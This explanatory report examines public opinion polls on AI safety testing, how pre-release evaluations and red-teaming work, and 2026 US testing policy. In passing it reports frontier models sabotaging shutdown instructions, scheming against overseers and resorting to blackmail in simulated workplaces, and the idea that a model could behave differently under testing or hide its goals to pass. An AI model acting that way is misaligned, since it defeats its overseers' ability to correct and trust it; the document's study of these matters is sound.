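# Public Trust in AI Safety Testing: What People Believe Pre-Release Tests Can Establish

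## What safety testing is, and four different things people can believe about it

AI safety testing is the examination of an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Specialists call testing done before public release "pre-deployment evaluation", which means the same as "pre-release testing". It mostly concerns the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People in the field call the most capable of these frontier models. Since 2023, governments and companies have cited testing as a main reason to feel safe about these models, and large majorities in polls want it. Pollsters have seldom asked whether the same people think it works.

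### What happens in a test

Testers usually begin with what the model can do. They pick an ability that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon, and write tasks to approximate it. For hacking, they may put the model in a sealed copy of a company network and see how far it gets. For biology, where the real task would be too dangerous to run, they ask the model hard laboratory questions, or compare how well novices plan an experiment with and without its help. They often test a version of the model that does not refuse, to find the most it could do. Then they compare the score with a threshold they fixed in advance. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance, since a better prompt or extra tools can raise the score.

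Testing safeguards requires a different approach. A released model should refuse certain requests, and companies often add separate filters that scan its inputs and outputs. Testers act as attackers and try to get past these protections, which is called red-teaming. They present a forbidden request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or have another AI model try thousands of variants. They record which attacks worked and how long each took to find. The developer fixes what it can, and the testers try again.

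Testers also want to know how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. They might give it a long office task, let it come across a message about its own shutdown, and watch whether it lies or interferes. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) cites controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged shutdown instructions and schemed against their overseers. These results are hard to interpret because models may behave differently in a real office, and some show signs of recognising that the situation is staged.

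The developer normally then compares the results with its own written safety policy and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, limit it to certain customers, or hold it back. Many developers publish some of the results in a document called a system card. The AI Policy Institute recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of partners working on defence.

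Developers do most of the testing themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also test some models before release, as do private organisations. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that pursue a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Testing by a body that is neither the developer nor the customer is called third-party evaluation. The developer generally decides how much time and access outside testers get.

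### From Bletchley to the US debate of 2026

Safety testing became a public promise in November 2023, at an AI safety summit the British government held at Bletchley Park. Leading AI companies agreed there that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release, and Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do this work. Days before the summit, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. A nine-country poll asked the public about the idea of testing the same year.

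President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect. The agreements gave officials access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, as Wccftech reported when the companies signed. The new administration renegotiated the Biden-era agreements and replaced the institute with CAISI, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

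On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework around it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its benchmark covers only hacking, which is much narrower than what most people probably picture when a pollster mentions safety testing.

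Events that same month made the voluntary part look doubtful. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. O'Brien (2026) reported both episodes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. By 1 July, the Commerce Department was about to lift its export controls on both Anthropic models, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

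The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline but kept it secret. Officials would not tell Axios what it contained or who had seen it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would learn the details, and CBS News reported that the text was still secret on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists criticised the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and no qualified outsider is in a position to catch a mistake (*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

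By then the debate had moved on to whether rules should be mandatory. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluations that models must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The White House preferred agreement with industry and announced an accord on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A week later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call,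 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

### What the law requires in December 2026

No federal law in the United States requires companies to test a frontier model before releasing it. Six companies that signed the September accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Since January 2026, however, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law does not require an official to approve anything.

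Three proposals in Congress would change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. The MONITOR Act would require official approval before release but leave the testing to independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, despite what the June order says about preclearance. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

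In Britain, testing before release is voluntary, and the AI Security Institute works with the access that companies grant it. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, to evaluate them, attack them as an adversary would, and document the results. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. However, developers may run the tests themselves and don't need official permission to release a model. "Required testing" can therefore mean tests that a company runs and documents itself, as in Europe, or a government veto over release, as in the American bills. If a poll question doesn't specify which, people who want quite different things will answer yes.

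### Four beliefs, and one person who holds them

A person can hold four separate views about testing, and each takes its own question to measure. Ruth, an invented respondent who spent her career inspecting lifts, would answer like this:

| What the question measures | A question that would measure it | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in efficacy | How much of the serious harm that AI might cause can testing find or prevent? | Perhaps a third |
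| Support for required testing | Should the law oblige companies to have models tested before release? | Yes |
| Trust in the tester | Would this body test competently and report honestly? | The company, no; outside experts, probably |
| Expected safety level | How small should the risk be before a model goes on sale? | As small as the risk of flying |

Ruth's answers are consistent. She knows that inspectors miss things even in lifts, which are simple, and she thinks a model that millions of people will use in unplanned ways must be far harder to inspect. She still wants the law because a third of the harm is worth catching, and a company that expects an inspection has a reason to fix faults beforehand. If a pollster asks her only about mandatory testing, she will say yes, and a newspaper may then report that the public has faith in AI testing, even though Ruth has very little. Someone else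 might think tests work well and still oppose a mandate because companies already run them.

If Ruth wants AI to be as safe as flying and thinks tests catch a third of the harm, a passed test should not satisfy her. A survey will miss this if it never asks what level of safety she expects. The question "Do you trust AI safety testing?" is also ambiguous. Ruth could say no because she doubts the method, which calls for better tests, or because she doubts the company using it, which calls for a different tester.

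### How to read a poll on testing

The most reliable way to learn what a population thinks is to survey a probability sample, in which people are selected at random with known chances. That is slow and expensive, so many polls on AI instead use an opt-in panel of people who signed up to answer questionnaires. The pollster then weights their answers so that the mix of respondents resembles the population. The AI Policy Institute did this for its survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, weighting by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting corrects the mix only on those traits. If people who answer web surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, the weighted results will still overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

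The margin of error is the range within which a result should fall 95 times in 100 if chance in picking respondents were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is about 0.98/√*n*, which gives ±3.1 points for 1,007 people. The institute reports ±4.2 points, the margin for a random sample of about 540. Weighting often reduces precision in this way. The margin is larger for subgroups. Assuming the same loss of precision, it is about ±7 points for the roughly 339 Republicans in the survey. Among them, 65% supported government national-security testing of the most capable models, compared with 56% of Democrats. If the two groups are of similar size, chance alone could produce that nine-point gap.

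The margin does not cover bias from who joins a panel. As a check, the institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results were close. But YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, so the check would have missed any bias the two panels share.

Question wording usually affects survey results more than chance does. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. All eight questions asked what the government should do, not how much a test can find. Some of its other questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, a format in which some respondents will agree with almost anything out of politeness or haste. Its three agree/disagree statements on keeping AI under human control drew 82% to 86% agreement, more than any of the eight oversight questions. This may be partly because of that tendency to agree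 and partly because few people oppose an off switch, but the survey can't separate the two. One of the statements also combines two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should address it.

A forced choice, in which people pick between stated alternatives, removes the effect of people's tendency to agree with statements, but the result depends on which alternatives are offered. When the institute asked voters to choose between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and a ban on having one, 57% chose the ban. When the data centre came with safety rules, 38% chose the identically worded ban.

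Excluding "not sure" answers can also change a poll's results. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, with 13% unsure. Excluding the unsure voters would raise support for required review to 75% without any change in opinion.

Many of those who did pick a side may have had no view until they were asked. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. AI testing does exist, but few respondents will have read a system card, and those who haven't must rely on the question's wording. In the institute's survey, 71% supported "mandatory pre-release safety testing" and 59% supported federal national-security testing. Some of that 12-point gap may reflect a considered preference between the two policies, and some may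 only reflect a warmer response to the word "safety".

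## The study that asked people how far testing can prevent harm

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) appears to be the only study that asks the public directly how well AI testing works. It asked 815 Americans how far testing can prevent various problems with AI systems. The average answer was lukewarm, and confidence fell among people who had just read about the dangers of AI.

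The researchers, who work at New York University and Boston University, mainly wanted to know whether people see AI differently after reading that a model "thinks" or "understands" than after reading the same facts in more mechanical terms. They thought the wording might shift opinions on five topics: testing, blame for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, and AI's overall effect on society. They expected people without a technical background to know little about testing, and included it to see whether wording affects views on a more technical matter. As a result, the study has a careful experiment on wording but only a rough measure of what people think tests can do.

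### The six questions

The researchers recruited participants between January and May 2026 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their main language. The researchers removed anyone who had a degree in computing or had taken a course on AI. Each person received $16.50 to answer a survey, read three articles about AI, and answer a second survey. This took 38 minutes on average. Three comprehension questions followed each article, and the researchers excluded people who got fewer than seven of the nine right, which left 815 of the original 900.

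Each survey had three questions about testing. All six began "To what extent can testing an AI system" and differed only in how they ended:

| Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|
| eliminate flaws? | prevent its use for harmful purposes? |
| prevent it from being hacked or broken into? | prevent false statements in the outputs? |
| prevent people from being harmed by it? | prevent unexpected outcomes? |

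People could answer "not at all", "to a small extent", "to a moderate extent", "to a large extent", "to a very large extent" or "unsure". The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score for each survey.

That average combines different beliefs. Someone might think testing catches most false statements but does nothing to stop a criminal from misusing an accurate model. The paper doesn't report results for the six questions separately, so readers can't tell whether people make such distinctions.

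The word "prevent" also makes the answers harder to interpret, because a test can only find a problem, and somebody then has to fix it or hold the model back. A person who thinks tests are excellent but expects companies to ignore the results could reasonably answer "to a small extent". The scores therefore probably reflect some distrust of developers as well as doubts about testing.

### Small or moderate confidence

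Before participants read anything, the average scores of the experiment's five groups ranged from 2.07 to 2.33, with an overall average of 2.19. The researchers don't say how they converted verbal answers into numbers, so the meaning of that average is unclear. If "not at all" counts as 0 and "to a very large extent" as 4, then 2.19 is slightly above "to a moderate extent". If the scale runs from 1 to 5, it is slightly above "to a small extent". The paper's statistical settings don't show which scale was used, because they depend only on the scale's range, which is four points either way.

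Answers on another topic make the first reading more likely. The same survey asked people how much they agreed with three statements about human control. These said that AI systems can influence people's opinions and decisions, that humans may come to rely on them too heavily, and that more advanced systems may become harder to override. The groups averaged about 3.2, which is a little stronger than "agree" on a scale from 0 to 4 but barely past "neither agree nor disagree" on a scale from 1 to 5. The stronger agreement seems right, since few people would dispute these statements.

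The second survey had stronger statements on control, including one that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. The groups who had read about recommendation systems averaged just under 2.5. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, they leaned towards disagreement. That would be surprising in a country where 73% of adults are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

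So the average participant probably thought that testing works to a moderate extent, assuming the researchers coded both topics the same way. "A small extent" remains possible, but either way the average is well short of "to a large extent".

An average also doesn't measure how much people disagree. On the 0-to-4 scale, a group would average 2 if everyone chose "moderate", or if half chose "not at all" and half chose "to a very large extent". The paper doesn't show how the answers were spread.

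It also doesn't show how many people were unsure about each question. The testing results cover 786 people, 29 fewer than the full sample, presumably because those 29 answered "unsure" to all three questions in at least one survey. The other 96% gave some opinion each time, but many may have formed it on the spot, especially since the researchers had expected them to know little about the subject.

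### What the articles changed

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long. Two packets explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which choose what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer. For each technology, one packet used human-like wording and the other avoided it. For example, OpenAI's models "spend more time thinking before they respond" in one version and "undergo a more in-depth computational process" in the other. The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained three articles about the risks of AI in their original wording.

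| Packet | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 171 | 2.14 | 2.32 | +0.18 |
| Language models, mechanical wording | 155 | 2.07 | 2.34 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 182 | 2.22 | 2.38 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 183 | 2.33 | 2.46 | +0.13 |
| Dangers of AI | 95 | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 |

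Hou and colleagues judged these changes mainly with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data | there is an effect) ÷ P(data | there is no effect)

To calculate the top half, the researchers had to decide what sizes of effect to expect if there was one. For testing, they used a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point, which treats small effects as more likely than large ones. By the convention they followed, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence for an effect, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one below one third favours there being no effect.

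The Bayes factor for the fall in confidence after the risk articles was 36.87, which means the data are about 37 times as probable if confidence changed as if it did not. Someone who had considered the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 97% sure that confidence changed.

Human-like wording made no meaningful difference. Confidence rose by an average of 0.17 points after the human-like versions and 0.20 after the mechanical ones, and the evidence favoured no effect by a factor of about eight. For the language-model articles alone, the factor was only about three, and it dropped to 1.69 when the researchers assumed that any effect would be smaller, so wording could still have a slight effect for language models.

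### How large the fall really was

The published 0.32-point fall is hard to interpret on its own because people answered different questions before and after reading. If the later questions were easier to answer favourably, scores would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

Confidence scores rose in all four groups that read neutral articles, and chance is unlikely to explain all four increases. Hou and colleagues write that only changes in the "Doomsday" group remain statistically significant after correcting for testing 13 outcomes at once, but by their own p-values, two of the four increases in confidence also remain significant.

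A fairer estimate compares the risk group with the neutral groups, since everyone answered the same two sets of questions. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its published averages allow a rough one. The average change in the neutral groups was (0.18 + 0.27 + 0.16 + 0.13) ÷ 4, or about +0.19. Subtracting that from the risk group's change of −0.32 gives −0.51. Reading about AI's dangers therefore lowered confidence in testing by about half a point compared with reading neutral articles. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way.

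The results on human control show why subtracting the neutral groups' change matters. Agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell by 0.14 points among people who read the risk articles and by an average of 0.54 in the neutral groups. The later statements were harder to accept, including one that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Compared with the neutral groups, people who read the risk articles became about 0.4 points more worried, which is much more plausible than a drop in worry after reading about AI systems going rogue.

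Half a point may still overstate how much the risk articles lowered confidence in testing, because the neutral articles may have raised it. People answered an identically worded question about AI's overall effect on society both times, and their answers became slightly more positive after every neutral packet. The language-model packets also included an OpenAI announcement that could make testing look effective. It reported that a new model scored 84 out of 100 on a test of resistance to misuse, compared with 22 for earlier models.

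The study didn't include a group that read no articles, so it can't separate these explanations. The risk articles lowered confidence by about 0.5 points if the rise among people who read neutral articles came entirely from easier questions, and by about 0.3 points if it came entirely from the neutral articles themselves. Hou and colleagues treated half a point, an eighth of the scale, as a small but meaningful effect.

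### What the risk articles told people about testing

The risk packet included arguments against relying on safety testing, though none of the packets contained an article mainly about it. In an extract from a paper by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, people read that an AI could behave differently in safety tests than in the real world, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. It might even hide its goals to pass. Participants who found this convincing had a specific reason to lower their score.

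The second article was a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google and warned about the technology. Hinton said it was "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from using AI for bad things. This came close to giving participants an answer to a question they were asked soon afterwards, which was how far testing can prevent an AI system from being used for harmful purposes.

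In the third article, Anthropic described simulated workplaces in which models from every major developer it tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful behaviour. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. A reader could take this as a success for testing, because the testers had found the problem before it hurt anyone. If some participants saw it that way, their answers did not outweigh the others'.

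The drop in confidence might therefore come from a new argument about testing, from general alarm about AI, or from both. General alarm clearly increased, since the same people's view of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on an unchanged question. To tell the two apart, an experiment would need one packet about the weaknesses of tests and another that described AI's dangers without mentioning tests.

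Participants took the second survey right after reading the articles, so we don't know whether the change lasted. Some may also have guessed that the three alarming articles were meant to change their views and answered accordingly. Still, reading a few pages moved the average response, which suggests that many people do not hold firm views on testing.

### Who answered, and what they may have pictured

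The sample does not represent the American public. The median age was 37, and only 7% were over 60. Democrats and Democratic leaners made up 43%, compared with 26% for Republicans. Almost nine in ten had used a chatbot. Age could matter a good deal, since in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. If people who are more concerned about AI also tend to doubt testing, as the experiment's results weakly suggest, a representative sample would probably have shown less confidence in testing.

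The comprehension check may also have biased the results, because it removed 19% of the people who read the mechanical articles on language models but only 3% of those who read the risk articles. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they read. Everyone also answered the testing questions in the same order, so earlier questions could have influenced later answers. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend shuffling the questions.

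A bigger problem is that the researchers never defined "testing". Their questions don't specify who runs the tests, what they look for, or whether they take place before release. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), another Prolific survey, of 960 Americans, gives some indication of what people may have imagined. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in an AI system's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin with a developer's decisions about design and release.

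Many of the people who answered the testing questions may therefore have pictured someone checking a chatbot's answers for mistakes, which is very different from testing whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A person could be fairly confident about the first kind of test and have no opinion about the second. The average of 2.19 is best read as a view of AI testing in general, not of the pre-release evaluations that governments and companies argue about.

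### Other surveys come close

No other survey seems to have asked people directly how well AI safety testing works. One may have gone unnoticed, because there are so many surveys about AI. The AI SHARE database, described in an article for the US think tank Brookings, holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies of opinion on AI. Several recent surveys have asked closely related questions.

Noetel (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey, 9 in 10 Australians said mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection would increase their trust in AI. This is weak evidence that most Australians expect these safeguards to do some good, since people who thought them all useless would be unlikely to give that answer. But the result covers the four measures together, and testing may have contributed little to it. It also concerns trust, which could rise a great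 deal even if people expected tests to catch only a few more problems.

Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) covers Australians' views of their government's AI plans. Only 9% of respondents had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, so Minderoo briefly explained what these were meant to do before asking for an opinion. The answers therefore concern an institution and a plan that most people had just learned about, and do not show how much people think a test can find.

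One answer option in the Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 comes closer. When asked what US companies should do about the pace of development, 30% of Americans chose to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". Taken literally, this answer implies that nobody can properly evaluate the systems yet but that somebody eventually will. Some respondents may have meant that, while others may have chosen it only because they wanted development to stop.

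In 2023 the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a poll that asked people in nine countries whether independent experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe". In Britain, 76% agreed. The wording implied that testing can ensure safety, so people who wanted the tests but doubted that they could ensure safety had no way to say so. A second question, about a government-backed institute that would "test if it is safe", didn't imply this, and 62% of Britons supported the institute. The difference between the two results can't measure belief in testing, because the second question also changed who would do the tests.

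## Polls on requiring tests before release

Polls since 2023 have repeatedly found majorities, ranging from 51% to 89%, in favor of testing AI systems before release. Much of the variation seems to come from how pollsters asked the question. Several questions are also worded as if tests make AI safe.

### A nine-country survey in 2023

In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's 2023 *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, most people in all nine countries polled agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe". Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. Support for a government-backed institute that would evaluate powerful AI ranged from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy. The other countries were Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and the US. Deltapoll questioned between 1,090 and 1,164 adults online in each country from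 9 to 13 October 2023, and weighted the answers to match each country's adult population.

Chance can't explain the 17-point gap between Japan and Britain, but differences in how people answer surveys might explain some of it. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do, and Deltapoll's questionnaire seems to have included a middle option. On a separate statement about the risk of extinction from AI, no more than 56% agreed and no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so at least 31% in every country did neither. If the testing question offered the same answers, many of the Japanese respondents who didn't agree with testing were probably undecided.

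Fear of AI doesn't seem to explain the differences between countries. In Singapore and Italy, the largest group thought AI had more benefits than risks, yet Singapore tied for the highest support for independent tests and Italy had the highest support for an institute. In Japan, the largest group thought AI had more risks than benefits, yet support was the lowest on both questions. Some people may want AI tested without being afraid of it, as many do with cars.

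### American polls in 2025 and 2026

Most of the later polls come from the United States, and several of the sponsors want AI regulated. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It published its poll, *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, under a headline that began "By 20 to 1". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI rules, gave its survey of Republican voters to The Hill, which summarised it in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

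Other pollsters have no obvious cause to promote. Verasight, a commercial survey company, paid for the poll it reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and Quinnipiac is a university. Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt, surveyed Iowa and Ohio shortly before the midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* that Inquire's memo doesn't name who paid for the survey.

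| Poll | When and whom | Proposal | For | Against | Took no side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress | 2025, 2,000 adults | Companies "required to prove their systems are safe" before release | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | 7 May 2026, 1,000 Americans | The White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, in The Hill | May 2026, Republican voters | Mandatory testing, with voluntary testing or no testing as the alternatives | 71% | 29% | None reported |
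| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% | 11% | None reported |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | "Independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% | 9% | 5% |
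| Inquire, in Stanciuc | 19–22 October 2026, 501 likely voters in Iowa and 504 in Ohio | Government safety testing before deployment | 85% in Iowa, 87% in Ohio | Not reported | Not reported |

These proposals differ in who would do the testing and whether a model could fail. Verasight also found 89% support for making companies publish the results of their safety tests, and 80% for letting the federal government block a system "if it is found to pose a risk". At least 9% of respondents therefore wanted an independent review but didn't want the government to be able to stop a release because of it. The question about blocking didn't specify how large the risk would have to be, and almost any AI system poses some risk.

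### Eight versions of the question in one survey

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters eight questions about federal oversight, so its survey helps show how wording affects answers. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, which is much more informative than the short labels in its report. The fourth column of the table below leaves out voters who were not sure.

| What voters supported or preferred | For | Against | For, among those with a view | Democrats for | Republicans for |
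|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test the most advanced models for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 72% | 56% | 65% |
| Government-led safety standards, over company-led ones | 62% | 24% | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| A more formal safety review before release, by executive order | 65% | 19% | 77% | 64% | 66% |
| Required government review, over voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 75% | 70% | 62% |
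| A formal review process, over relying mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% | 77% | 76% | 64% |
| More focus on safety review, over more focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Required guardrails, over no regulation | 78% | 8% | 91% | 82% | 77% |

Six of the eight questions concern tests or reviews before release, and support on those runs from 59% to 71%. The highest figure, 78%, comes from a question about mandatory safety measures rather than testing. It offered voters an unpopular alternative, under which "AI systems themselves would not be subject to regulatory requirements" and only users would answer for anything illegal. The question about government-led standards is mainly about who should set the rules.

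Most of the questions included an argument against oversight. On the bill requiring safety tests, voters read that opponents thought it "would slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development". On national-security testing, the stated objections were government influence over private companies and slower American progress. On the executive order, they were red tape, slower innovation and too much official control over which products reach the public. The institute says its central questions present regulation with the counterargument, but the question that produced 78% only describes the two options, without any argument against guardrails.

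National-security testing drew 12 points less support than the safety-testing bill. Both full questions use the word "safety", so that word can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that government experts would test the models under the national-security proposal, while under the bill Congress would require companies to run the tests, which may sound less intrusive. In the question about the bill, supporters also make a stronger claim, that it "would prevent dangerous AI systems from causing large-scale harm", while supporters of national-security testing say only that it would help the government catch serious risks.

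Question order may also have mattered. If the questions were numbered in the order voters saw them, the national-security question was the first about AI in the survey, and the safety-testing bill came twenty questions later, after voters had read repeatedly about bioweapons, cyberattacks and losing control of AI. Nobody knows how much of the 12-point difference this explains.

### How the answer options change the result

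Verasight's 89% looks much higher than the AI Policy Institute's 71%, and they polled a week apart. Much of the gap could come from the answers on offer. The institute let voters say they were not sure, and 16% did. Leaving them out gives:

71 ÷ (71 + 13) = 0.845, or about 85%

Verasight apparently did not offer an undecided option. Its published scale for the question on disclosing test results has four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and the shares add up to 100%. Its figures for independent review also include no undecided respondents. When undecided respondents are excluded from the other poll, the two polls differ by four or five points, which is close to what chance alone could produce.

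This calculation assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else if the institute had pressed them. Support could have been anywhere from 71%, if all of them had opposed the bill, to 87%, if all of them had backed it. Verasight's sample probably included many undecided people too. When the same survey offered an unsure option on other questions about AI policy, 33% chose it on one and 35% on another. On a question about a specific dispute over whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Many of the 89% who supported independent review may not have held that view strongly.

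People who take no side also affect the comparison between two polls of Republican voters. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% preferred mandatory testing, with no undecided group in the published results. A month later, the AI Policy Institute offered voters a similar choice, and 62% of Republicans preferred required review, or 72% of those who chose a side. That is almost the same as the first poll's result, so the nine-point gap between the headline figures is not evidence that support fell.

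The "20 to 1" result is harder to reconcile with the rest. The Institute for Family Studies divided the 82% who supported the White House's proposal by the 4% who opposed it. In a sample of 1,000, that 4% is about 40 people, and chance could easily move it to 3% or 5%. The ratio would then be 27 to 1 or 16 to 1, which makes it an unreliable measure of public opinion. The middle answer was "neutral", so mildly sceptical people could also choose that instead of opposing the proposal.

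The AI Policy Institute asked about much the same White House proposal a month later and found 65% for and 19% against. It told voters what opponents said, whereas the Institute for Family Studies' article, which describes its question without quoting it in full, mentions no opposing argument. That difference probably explains a good part of the extra opposition, though events might have contributed. Eight days before the AI Policy Institute's survey began, Trump signed his June order, which made government access to new models voluntary. Voters were therefore considering a possible formal review just after the president had chosen a weaker measure.

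The difference is even larger on national security. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 88% wanted AI systems evaluated for national security, while in the AI Policy Institute poll, 59% supported having government experts do this before release. The 29-point gap is not evidence that opinion changed between May and June, because the two polls asked different questions.

Inquire's poll shows a similar drop among the same people. In Iowa, 85% supported government testing as one of ten proposals, all of which won at least 73%. But when voters had to choose between "reasonable AI safety measures" and putting innovation first with fewer rules, 67% chose safety, even if the US would not always lead the AI race. In Ohio the figures were 87% and 67%. The proposals aren't identical, so the drop can't be attributed to format alone. Still, respondents can support an item in a list without giving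 anything up, which they can't do when they have to choose.

Mentioning a drawback doesn't always reduce support this much. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower AI development, and 86% still said yes. Perhaps people mind slower progress less than they mind government control, which the question didn't mention. Or "independent safety standards" may sound better than a government review.

### What people want tested

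News reports often make poll questions sound closer to the current debate about frontier models than they were. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* described support in political battlegrounds for a government-designed test "to ensure that AI models are safe". The story almost certainly refers to a survey series in 11 competitive states and 28 congressional districts, described in Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In that series, the test is for AI programs "that make critical decisions", with health insurance claims and hiring as examples. Someone who wants an official to check that a hiring program doesn't discriminate may not have considered whether a chatbot could help build a weapon.

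Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that the series' two waves reached 19,564 adults between 27 May and 1 July and another 19,949 between 21 July and 17 August. These large samples make the percentages precise, but the percentages still measure only responses to the questions asked.

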